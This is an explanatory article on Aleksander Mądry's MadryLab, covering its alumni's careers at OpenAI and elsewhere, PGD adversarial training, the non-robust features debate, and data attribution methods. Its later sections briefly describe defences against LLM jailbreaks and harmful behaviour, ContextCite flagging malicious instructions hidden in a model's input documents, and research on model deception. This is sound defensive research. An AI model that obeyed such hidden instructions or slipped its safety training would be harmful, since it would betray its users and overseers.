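# Aleksander Mądry's influence through MadryLab students and alumni

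## Who trained in MadryLab, and where did they go?

MadryLab is the machine-learning research group of Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It is best known for studying why neural networks fail when someone changes their inputs very slightly, and how the examples a network learns from shape what it does. Most of the students who did that work have since left MIT. At least five went to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Mądry joined it in 2023.

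"Lab alumni" covers people who did a doctorate, a master's or undergraduate project, or a postdoc in the group. It excludes people who only co-wrote papers with the group, such as the well-known researcher Ludwig Schmidt, whom readers of those papers could easily mistake for a former student.

### Classifiers and how to fool them

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, for instance "dog" to a photograph. Modern classifiers are usually neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic controlled by millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a classifier using a training set, which contains inputs whose labels they already know, and a loss, a formula that measures how wrong the classifier is on each input. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label, which is about 0.1 if that probability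 is 90% and about 2.3 if it is 10%. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the average loss on the training set. To make an adversarial example, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input in whatever direction raises the loss, until the classifier gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to see.

A simplified example helps explain how such small changes can do so much. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number in an image by a weight and adds up the results. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that an attacker may change each number by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the total rises by about 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the total by about 0.04. So the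 classifier can be reliable under ordinary noise and still be fooled by a deliberate change that is no larger. Real networks are far more complicated, and the lab eventually offered a different and more surprising explanation for them, based on patterns in the data itself.

### From graphs to neural networks

Mądry came to this subject from theoretical computer science. According to his homepage, he received his doctorate from MIT in 2011, spent a year as a postdoc at Microsoft Research New England, and then taught at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, until he joined the MIT faculty in early 2015. His thesis was about algorithms for graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Much of his early work was on the maximum flow problem, which involves finding how much a network can carry from one point to another when each link has a limited capacity. In 2011 he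 and four co-authors won a best-paper award at STOC, one of the field's main conferences, for a faster way to approximate the maximum flow by treating the network as an electrical circuit. One of the co-authors was Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI alignment researcher. In 2013 a paper Mądry wrote alone, also based on electrical flows, won the equivalent award at FOCS, the other main theory conference.

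Mądry shifted quickly from algorithms toward machine learning. His list of selected papers has two entries for 2017, both on algorithms. For 2018 it has six on machine learning and three on algorithms, and that spring he taught a course called "Science of Deep Learning". He was still publishing on algorithms for network flows in 2021.

Some of the researchers changed subject with Mądry. Dimitris Tsipras and Adrian Vladu were among his co-authors on a 2017 paper that used advanced optimisation methods to rescale matrices. Both then worked on the lab's 2018 paper on adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated against it during training. That paper also relies on optimisation, which may partly explain why a group of algorithms researchers could move into the field so quickly.

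After that, most of the listed papers involved a core of four students: Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom. At least one of them is an author on 19 of the 23 machine-learning papers from 2018 to 2021, and all four are authors on six. None of them is an author on the remaining four, which are *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which Mądry wrote with Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and Wieland Brendel, and one paper each on verifying robustness, backdoor attacks and training generative networks. The list is selective and stops in 2021, so it undercounts students who arrived later. But it suggests that a handful of people who often worked together produced much of the lab's work in its best-known period.

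### The alumni

| Name | Tie to the lab | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Dimitris Tsipras | Doctorate, 2021 | Stanford, then OpenAI |
| Shibani Santurkar | Doctorate, 2021, co-advised by Nir Shavit | Stanford, then OpenAI |
| Andrew Ilyas | Doctorate, co-advised by Constantinos Daskalakis | Stein Fellow at Stanford, then faculty at Carnegie Mellon |
| Logan Engstrom | Doctoral student | Still on MIT's list of graduate students in December 2025 |
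| Hadi Salman | Doctorate | Research lead at OpenAI |
| Saachi Jain | Doctorate, 2024 | OpenAI; interim head of safety systems from July 2026 |
| Kai Xiao | Doctorate | OpenAI, still there in March 2026 |
| Eric Wong | Postdoc, after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon | Faculty at the University of Pennsylvania |

Tsipras is the clearest example of a student shaped by Mądry. He came to MIT with an engineering diploma from the National Technical University of Athens, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Dimitris Tsipras* lists Mądry as his only adviser. His thesis, *Learning Through the Lens of Robustness* (2021), deals partly with steering a model towards patterns that still hold in new environments, and partly with rewriting a trained model's prediction rules directly, using almost no new data. Santurkar and Ilyas each had a second adviser at MIT, so Mądry was not solely responsible for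 their training. Santurkar's was Shavit, who works on parallel computing, and Ilyas's was Daskalakis, who works on game theory and learning.

Before MIT, Salman spent two years at Microsoft Research, first as an AI resident and then as a research engineer, working on robustness in deep learning, a subject close to the lab's own work. Xiao earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science at MIT, then wrote a master's thesis there on the video game Cookie Clicker under the algorithms researcher Erik Demaine. One of Xiao's early papers with Mądry was about networks whose resistance to attack is easier to prove, and a later one measured how much image classifiers rely on the background of a picture.

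Engstrom's current job is the least certain of the group. He was an MIT undergraduate before joining the doctoral programme, and his undated homepage describes him as a final-year student advised by Mądry and holding a Google fellowship. His directory entry at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, *Logan Engstrom*, still listed him as a graduate student when the laboratory last updated it on 4 December 2025. He may well have moved on in the year since.

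The students describe their doctoral work in similar words. Salman writes of "robust and reliable machine learning systems" fit for use in the real world. Xiao gives the field of the doctorate as robust and reliable machine learning. Facebook Research's 2020 fellowship profile of Dimitris Tsipras describes the goal of his research as systems "robust and reliable enough for real-world deployment". The CSAIL project that lists Mądry as its lead and Engstrom as a member is called "Reliable and Robust Machine Learning". Students do borrow language from their group's grant applications, so the phrase is weak evidence of how any of them thinks. But it suggests a shared programme of making models dependable enough to deploy, using attacks to find their weaknesses.

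By the time Saachi Jain finished, the emphasis had moved from attacks to data. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists Jain's thesis, *A Data-Based Perspective on Model Reliability*, under 2024. It lists two papers from the same year, written with Mądry, Ilyas and others, about fixing a model's failures on particular groups of people by choosing its training data differently. One uses datamodels, the lab's tool for predicting a model's output from the examples it trained on. At OpenAI, Jain led the safety training team, which trains the company's released models to be safe and reliable and studies deception by models.

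Eric Wong did his doctorate with Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, where he worked on defences against adversarial examples, and then came to MIT as a postdoc. He is therefore a lab alumnus, but he got his basic training elsewhere. He appears once on Mądry's list of papers, on a 2021 paper with Santurkar about making networks easier to debug.

Ludwig Schmidt is mainly a co-author of MadryLab's, and his doctoral adviser was Piotr Indyk, another algorithms researcher at MIT. He is easy to mistake for a student of the lab because he was at MIT at the right time and co-wrote six of the papers on Mądry's list, all from 2018 and 2019, including the first one on adversarial training. He is now on the faculty at Stanford.

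An Alexander Turner co-wrote the lab's 2019 paper *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Alex Turner, the AI alignment researcher known for work on power-seeking, did his doctorate at Oregon State University, and nothing beyond the name connects the two.

### Safety money for robustness research

Outside funders linked this work to AI safety before most of the alumni had jobs with "safety" in the title. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $330,792 over three years to Stanford to support Tsipras's early-career research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". That is about $110,000 a year, roughly the cost of funding one junior researcher. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, and Catherine Olsson was the grant investigator. It gave similar support to Santurkar's robustness research at Stanford.

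The grants show that one important funder thought robustness research could help with the risks of much more capable systems. They are weaker evidence of Mądry's own influence, since they went to two people who had already left his group and were at another university.

### Mądry at OpenAI, and who got there first

Mądry joined OpenAI in 2023 and led Preparedness, a new team that assessed catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In May 2024 OpenAI gave him a seat on its new Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board. Two months later it moved him from Preparedness to research, which The Information reported as a removal in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* (2024). He left the company in May 2026. On 23 October 2026, Duran San Juan reported in *El exjefe de seguridad de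 OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) that he was returning to OpenAI to work with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

Mądry gave his reasons on X. When he left, he had thought that making AI more useful to people mattered most. He believed AI progress had since entered a different phase, in which safety had to become a central priority. Pachocki replied that he had asked Mądry to return, and described the job as working out what the pace of progress implies and how that should affect OpenAI's strategy. That sounds closer to advising the leadership than to running a team of evaluators, though neither man said who, if anyone, would report to Mądry.

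The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded his old team, Preparedness, in July 2026, but OpenAI maintained that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

That same month Jain, one of Mądry's former students, took over a large part of OpenAI's safety work. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as head of safety systems and that Jain would fill the post until OpenAI found a permanent successor. Heidecke's work had included the preparedness evaluations, which test models for dangerous capabilities, so the job probably overlaps with what Mądry once ran. It is less clear how much authority the job carries. Under the same reorganisation, the safety teams report to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this gives safety staff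 an earlier say in decisions about models and products. Critics think that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a launch.

Five alumni work at the same company as Mądry, their former adviser. The dates only partly support the idea that they followed him there. Mądry started in 2023, probably mid-year or later, since the last MIT course on his teaching list ran that spring. Jain finished her doctorate in 2024 and almost certainly arrived after him.

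For the others, the public record mostly gives only the latest date they could have started at OpenAI. Xiao was there by April 2024, when Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) published *The Instruction Hierarchy*, about which commands a language model should obey when they conflict. Xiao was still there in March 2026, when Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) released *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset for the same problem, with Xiao as the last-named author. Tsipras had joined by the end of 2024, since the bibliography *Dimitris Tsipras* credits him on OpenAI's o1 safety report from that year. Any of them, as well as Santurkar or Salman, could have started before Mądry.

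Their career paths also count against the idea that the lab simply moved to OpenAI with Mądry. Tsipras and Santurkar left the lab in 2021, about two years before Mądry went to OpenAI, and both worked at Stanford in between. Ilyas chose a university career even though Mądry, his adviser, was by then at OpenAI. When Mądry left the company in May 2026, Jain stayed and was promoted within two months.

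## How did PGD training and non-robust features work, and what became of them?

MadryLab is known mostly for two ideas. The first, PGD training, trains classifiers to better resist adversarial attacks, and researchers still use it, now on language models as well as images. The second is that ordinary classifiers fail under these attacks because they rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. This explanation has good experimental support but is probably incomplete.

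### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of a robust classifier as one formula:

minimise over θ: E [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label and L the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, usually all those that change no pixel's value by more than the perturbation budget ε. E is the average over all images.

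The maximum inside the brackets represents an attacker looking for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The minimum outside represents the trainer choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the loss is small for every allowed change, none of them can fool the network. A good solution would therefore protect against every attack that uses only allowed changes, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

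The difficulty is finding the worst change. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, so nobody can try every combination. PGD starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats this update:

new x = Π [ x + α · sign(gradient of L) ]

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether raising its value would raise or lower the loss. PGD moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and Π then moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel started at brightness 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, ε is 8 and α is 2. The pixel may range from 92 to 108. If it is now at 107 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 109 and Π returns it to 108.

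Attacking a linear classifier, like the simplified one in the previous section, needs no such search, because the worst change moves every pixel value by the full ε against the sign of its weight. For a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and ε = 8/255, that lowers the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If a positive score means "dog" and the photograph scored 0.5, it now scores −0.46 and the classifier gets it wrong. A classifier that used only 300 of those pixel values, with zero weight on the rest, would lose only about 0.09. Adversarial training pushes a linear classifier toward using fewer pixel values, because an attacker can exploit every nonzero weight.

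A neural network's gradient varies as the image is altered, so PGD needs several steps and may still miss the alteration that raises the loss most. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended in many different places, but with very similar losses. The group conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network trained to withstand PGD would also withstand other gradient-based attacks. Their experiments support this conjecture for the networks they tested but don't prove it.

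Training then alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD, holds the perturbed images fixed and takes an ordinary training step on them. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, implies that this step lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in the experiments.

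On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the resulting network had 98.8% accuracy on normal images and 89.3% under the strongest attack the group tried, with a large budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. CIFAR-10 was much harder, and with ε = 8/255 the network had 87.3% accuracy on normal images and 45.8% under attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on normal images. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

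### What the 2017 paper added

Most of the ideas behind PGD training already existed. The statistician Abraham Wald studied min-max problems of this kind in the 1930s and 1940s. Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed adversarial training in 2014, using an attack that takes a single step of size ε. In 2015, two groups, one led by Ruitong Huang and the other by Uri Shaham, applied min-max formulas to adversarial training. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio used a repeated version of the single-step attack, which is essentially PGD.

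Mądry and colleagues added evidence that the inner problem is manageable in practice, and that training a large enough network against a multi-step attack gives lasting robustness. The earlier min-max papers had used one-step attacks, and Shaham's group had tested its defence only against a one-step attack. Such a test can be badly misleading. Mądry and colleagues found that when large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on one-step examples learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD.

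Outsiders soon tested the claim. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, for instance by adding a processing step with no usable gradient. Attacks like PGD then fail because they rely on the gradient, even though adversarial examples still exist. The researchers got around this by running the defence normally but calculating the gradient as if that step were smooth. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, and four fell to 0% accuracy.

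PGD training still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the figure its inventors had reported from their own attack. Athalye and colleagues noted that the method was hard to scale to ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and gave only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. But passing a test that most competing methods failed probably improved its reputation more than the original numbers did.

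### Useful patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many adversarial examples come from the data. Many researchers had treated them as flaws in the model, perhaps because it had too little training data or because images have so many dimensions.

In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The label y is +1 or −1.

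- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image.
- It is useful but non-robust if it agrees with the label on normal images but the attacker can push the average below zero.

For example, suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image. The average under attack is −0.2, so the feature now predicts the wrong label on average. Ordinary training does not discourage the use of such a feature, since it rewards anything that predicts the label.

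The best evidence is an experiment in which a network learns from images that all seem to have the wrong label:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Pick a wrong target label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a cat.
3. Perturb the image very slightly until the classifier outputs the target.
4. Relabel the image with the target. To a person, it is now a photograph of a dog with the label "cat".
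5. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on normal images with correct labels.

(With random targets, the pick occasionally matches the true label by chance.)

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is more striking because a network that learned only from what is visible in those images would call dogs cats. The trained network still reached 43.7% accuracy overall, so it must have learned something true about the classes from the perturbations.

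In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and rebuilt each training image to keep only the features that network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a fairly robust classifier. An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, and under the theory this is probably because both have learned the same non-robust features.

### How the explanation has held up

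The online journal Distill published a set of comments and replies in August 2019. In the sharpest comment, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that fool one network while ten others still lean towards the right label. These examples fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network had 2.5% accuracy on normal images, compared with 23.7% with PGD examples.

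Nakkiran also built a toy dataset of all-black and all-white images, with a little pixel noise and some wrong labels. A simple classifier can separate them robustly at ε = 0.9. But a network trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, failed on almost all test images under adversarial perturbations of ε = 0.01. Here the vulnerability came from overfitting, a bug in the usual sense.

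In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that bugs exist, only to claim that fixing every bug would still leave the adversarial examples that come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples neither transferred between networks nor taught a new network anything, as their theory would predict. Their reply seems right, and the original paper had already conceded in a footnote that other causes were possible, although its title is more sweeping.

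Nakkiran also objected that the formal definition is empty, because every dataset has non-robust features under it. Mądry's team answered this kind of objection less convincingly. When Gabriel Goh, then at OpenAI, showed that a useful robust feature plus useless noise could count as a useful non-robust feature, the team agreed that its framework allowed this but argued that its experiments showed something stronger than the definition captured. The relabelling result is therefore better supported than the mathematics around it.

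Two other comments offered different explanations for that result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of ordinary, visible features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version. The fixed-rule version controls for this because its visible features point to the wrong answer. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the second network was simply copying the first one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment works across different architectures, so the second network can't be copying weights, and that copying features is what they had proposed.

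In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned whether non-robust features are useful for anything except classification. They trained networks on robust-only and non-robust-only images using three methods that need no labels: matching two altered versions of an image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy that normal images gave with every method, while non-robust features kept as little as 31%.

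This narrows the 2019 claim without overturning it. The non-robust images came from a network trained with labels, so it isn't very surprising that they work best for that kind of training. Another finding by Li and colleagues is more damaging. Classifiers trained on the "robust" images had little robustness under stronger attacks, and hardly any when they were trained by the other methods. That weakens the evidence that changing the data alone can make a classifier robust.

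Newer explanations focus on the network's internal representations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm on normal inputs, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once, and the small errors add up much as they do in the linear example. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced the overlap.

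To study real networks, Gorton and Lewis used robust ImageNet models that MadryLab had released, from work led by Hadi Salman. They found indirect signs of less overlap in the more robust models. But nobody can yet change the overlap in a real network directly, so they couldn't show that it causes the vulnerability there. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes a related argument, using PGD to generate its attacks. The superposition account is also compatible with the relabelling result, because on this view the perturbations are made up of pieces of useful circuits.

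Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation of adversarial examples in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimated that the region of images an ordinary network confidently puts in one CIFAR-10 class spans about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of that class span roughly 20. Almost any image therefore lies close to every class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, though even the best remained far from the figure for real photographs. This geometry explains well why attacks are so easy, but it less obviously explains why a network could learn to recognise real cats from the perturbations, which non-robust features explain best.

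### Robust accuracy since 2017

*Auto-ART* (2026) credits the 2017 paper with setting the field's standard test, CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Researchers now usually run it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD, and publish the scores on the RobustBench leaderboard.

The best score has risen from 45.8% to about 75%, mostly through scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% with 300 million synthetic training images and ten PGD steps per image. Each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists their network first on the leaderboard. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, ranks another version of the same architecture slightly higher, at 75.28%. That version adds a filter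 from *MeanSparse* (2024). The filter blocks small variations around the average of each internal signal.

Scale alone probably won't make models fully robust. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack had changed around a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. Some of the gap between the models' scores and 100% therefore comes from invalid test images.

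Training methods that use less compute have not caught up either. Models trained with one-step methods still sometimes lose their robustness abruptly during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a safeguard that prevented this in all four of its CIFAR-10 runs and reached 50.45% with a small network. The only method that did better in the comparison was a multi-step version of PGD training, which used several times as much compute.

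Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on normal images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with standard models. On the main CIFAR-10 test, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on normal images than standard models with the same or a similar architecture, and 12 points less accurate than the best standard model. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap to matched models was 17.5 points. About half of these matches used a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. Among exact matches alone, the gaps were similar on CIFAR-10 but smaller on CIFAR-100, at 14 points.

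Tsipras and others had already argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the two goals in its title can conflict. Non-robust features offer a simple explanation, because adversarial training stops a network from using patterns that help it classify correctly. But the conflict may not be inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues described a toy problem in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but only adversarial training finds that classifier.

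### From pixels to language models

A word can't be changed by 8/255 as a pixel can, so an attacker has to swap whole words or word fragments, and searching through the combinations at every training step is very slow. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024) avoided this search by perturbing the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model converts text into. This required orders of magnitude less computation, and the models also became more resistant to attacks made of real text. According to *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), PGD is the usual way to find the perturbation.

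Latent adversarial training uses the 2017 objective but perturbs the model's activations, the numbers it computes in its middle layers, instead of pixels. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a targeted version, which needs a harmful and a harmless answer to each prompt. In the version described in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the attacker takes 16 PGD steps to make the harmless answer less likely and the harmful one more likely. The trainer then adjusts the weights to counteract this.

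Researchers are still extending the method. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation it requires. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies it to statements about personality, using perturbations that push the model to agree with undesirable statements.

In a photograph, a perturbation budget of 8/255 is roughly the largest change a person would fail to notice. A limit on changes to a language model's activations has no such interpretation, and a change within it may not match any text that someone could type. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method, MixAT, which adds some attacks on the text itself and performs better, so training only on perturbed activations probably leaves a model vulnerable to some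 attacks.

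## What are datamodels, and who uses data attribution now?

MadryLab's work on non-robust features had already attributed one way that classifiers fail to their training data. Its later work on data attribution examines more broadly how a model's output on a particular input would change if the model had trained on different examples. A datamodel predicts this change using a simple formula fitted to the results of many training runs. Researchers elsewhere now study data attribution in language models, often to find the training examples behind unwanted behaviour, though several of their recent papers propose new methods rather than adopting the lab's.

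### Predicting a model from its training set

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, picked one image and treated the whole of training as a function. A list of training examples goes in, and the trained network's output on that image comes out. Calculating this function exactly means training a new network every time, so they looked for a cheap approximation:

1. Draw a random subset of the training set, for example half of it.
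2. Train a network from scratch on that subset.
3. Record the network's margin on the chosen image. This is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a negative margin means a wrong answer.
4. Repeat many times, then fit a linear function that predicts the margin from the list of examples in the subset.

The result has this form:

predicted margin = θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θ_d s_d

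Here d is the number of training examples, s₁ is 1 if the subset contains the first example and 0 if it doesn't, and θ₁ is the weight of that example. The fit minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, λ(|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|), which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks without the penalty made worse predictions than datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks with it.

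Suppose the constant θ₀ is −0.4 and only five training images have nonzero weights, which are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. With all five in the training set, the predicted margin is 1.1, so the network should classify the image correctly. Without the first three, the margin is −0.3, so the network should misclassify it. Removing only the fifth image would raise the margin to 1.2, because its weight is negative. In real datamodels, the training images with large positive or negative weights tend to look like the chosen image. Those with positive weights tend to belong to the same class, and those with negative weights to a different one.

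For CIFAR-10, the group trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the 50,000 training images. Each network took 17 seconds to train on a high-end chip, so a single chip would need about 60 days to train them all. The group used the same networks to produce a datamodel for each of the 60,000 images in the collection. On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and real margins was above 0.99. Each real margin was an average over 100 networks trained on the same half, because networks trained on identical data still differ by chance. A datamodel therefore predicts the average behavior of such networks and can be wrong about any one of them.

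### Do the effects add up?

A linear datamodel gives each training example a fixed effect, but an example's real effect can depend on what else is in the training set. If two training photographs are nearly identical, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both changes the model's answer. A linear datamodel can only divide that effect between the two.

Ilyas and colleagues admitted that they had "very little justification" for the assumption, and tested it by removing images deliberately instead of at random. They removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, chosen by several criteria, such as the largest datamodel weights or the closest resemblance to the chosen image. They then retrained the networks and compared the actual change in margin with the predicted change. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite photographs. This test is more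 convincing than the one on random halves, because the datamodels had not been fitted to training sets of this kind.

The size of the random subsets also affects what a datamodel detects. For a photograph of a plane against a blue sky, large subsets each still contain plenty of similar planes, so no single one seems to matter and the datamodel may miss their combined effect. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of these planes, which reveals the effect, but they make it harder to spot an image that depends on just a few training examples. The group therefore fitted datamodels at several subset sizes, which required training more than three million networks for CIFAR-10 alone.

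They also used datamodels to find the smallest set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test image. For about half of the 300 test images they tried, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough, and for a fifth of them, fewer than 40. The best competing method had to remove more than 600 for that fifth. Retraining confirmed the datamodels' predictions in over 90% of cases. In another search, they found that about 10% of CIFAR-10's test images seem to show the same scene as a training image, which probably inflates reported accuracy on the dataset.

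### Cutting the cost

Researchers can feasibly train hundreds of thousands of networks on thumbnail-sized images, but not hundreds of thousands of large language models. In *TRAK* (2023), Sung Min Park, Kristian Georgiev and colleagues, including Ilyas and Mądry, replaced most of the retraining with calculation.

TRAK approximates a trained network as linear in its weights, which is roughly right for small changes to them. For each training example, it computes a gradient, the list of numbers showing how the output on that example would respond to a change in each weight. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one strongly affects the output on the other. With the linear approximation, a standard statistical formula estimates the effect of leaving an example out. Each gradient has as many entries as the network has weights, so TRAK greatly shortens it by multiplying it by a random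 matrix, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. Finally, it averages the results over a few separately trained networks to reduce the effect of chance.

TRAK matched methods that need thousands of networks while using only a handful. It loses some accuracy because real networks aren't linear and shortening the gradients discards information. Datamodels can still predict better with enough training runs.

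Applying datamodels to a prompt takes much less computation than applying them to training data, because no model has to be retrained. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) did this in *ContextCite*, which applies the datamodel method to the documents a language model reads before answering. ContextCite removes random sentences from the documents, measures how likely the model is to give the same answer without them, and fits a sparse linear function to the results. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the method needs few runs. In one example, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

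Using 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat the alternatives on summaries and question answering, including a method that uses the model's internal attention weights. It can also reveal malicious instructions hidden in the text, which it ranked as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time in tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. But someone still has to check whether a sentence that caused an answer actually supports it, since the model may have misinterpreted the sentence.

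### The older idea of influence functions

MadryLab did not invent data attribution. Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), five years before datamodels. An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training example counted very slightly less during training, then extrapolates to removing the example altogether:

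f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)

Here wᵢ is how much example i counts, normally 1, and f is the model's output. If the derivative for one example is 0.02, removing that example (taking its w from 1 to 0) should lower the output by about 0.02. A datamodel has the same linear form, but its weights come from training sets with large parts missing rather than from an infinitesimal change to the full set.

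For simple models such as logistic regression, the derivative has a convenient formula and the estimates are very accurate. Deep networks have no such formula, and the approximations researchers used instead were often poor. Ilyas and colleagues found that many of the training images these approximations ranked as most influential looked little like the image in question.

In 2020, Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang developed an even closer forerunner. They trained networks on random subsets and compared how often the networks classified an image correctly with and without a given training example. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, with unlimited networks, this comparison is equivalent to a rescaled datamodel fitted to right-or-wrong answers without the penalty. The lab improved the predictions considerably by recording margins, adding the penalty and training many more networks.

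Influence functions, the older approach, have also been applied to large language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation called EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters, far larger than those in MadryLab's own attribution tests.

### Calculating influence exactly

In 2025 the lab returned to influence functions and found a way to calculate them exactly. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, by lab students Engstrom and Ilyas and their colleagues, computes metagradients, which measure how a trained model's output responds to a choice made before training, such as how much weight to give each example.

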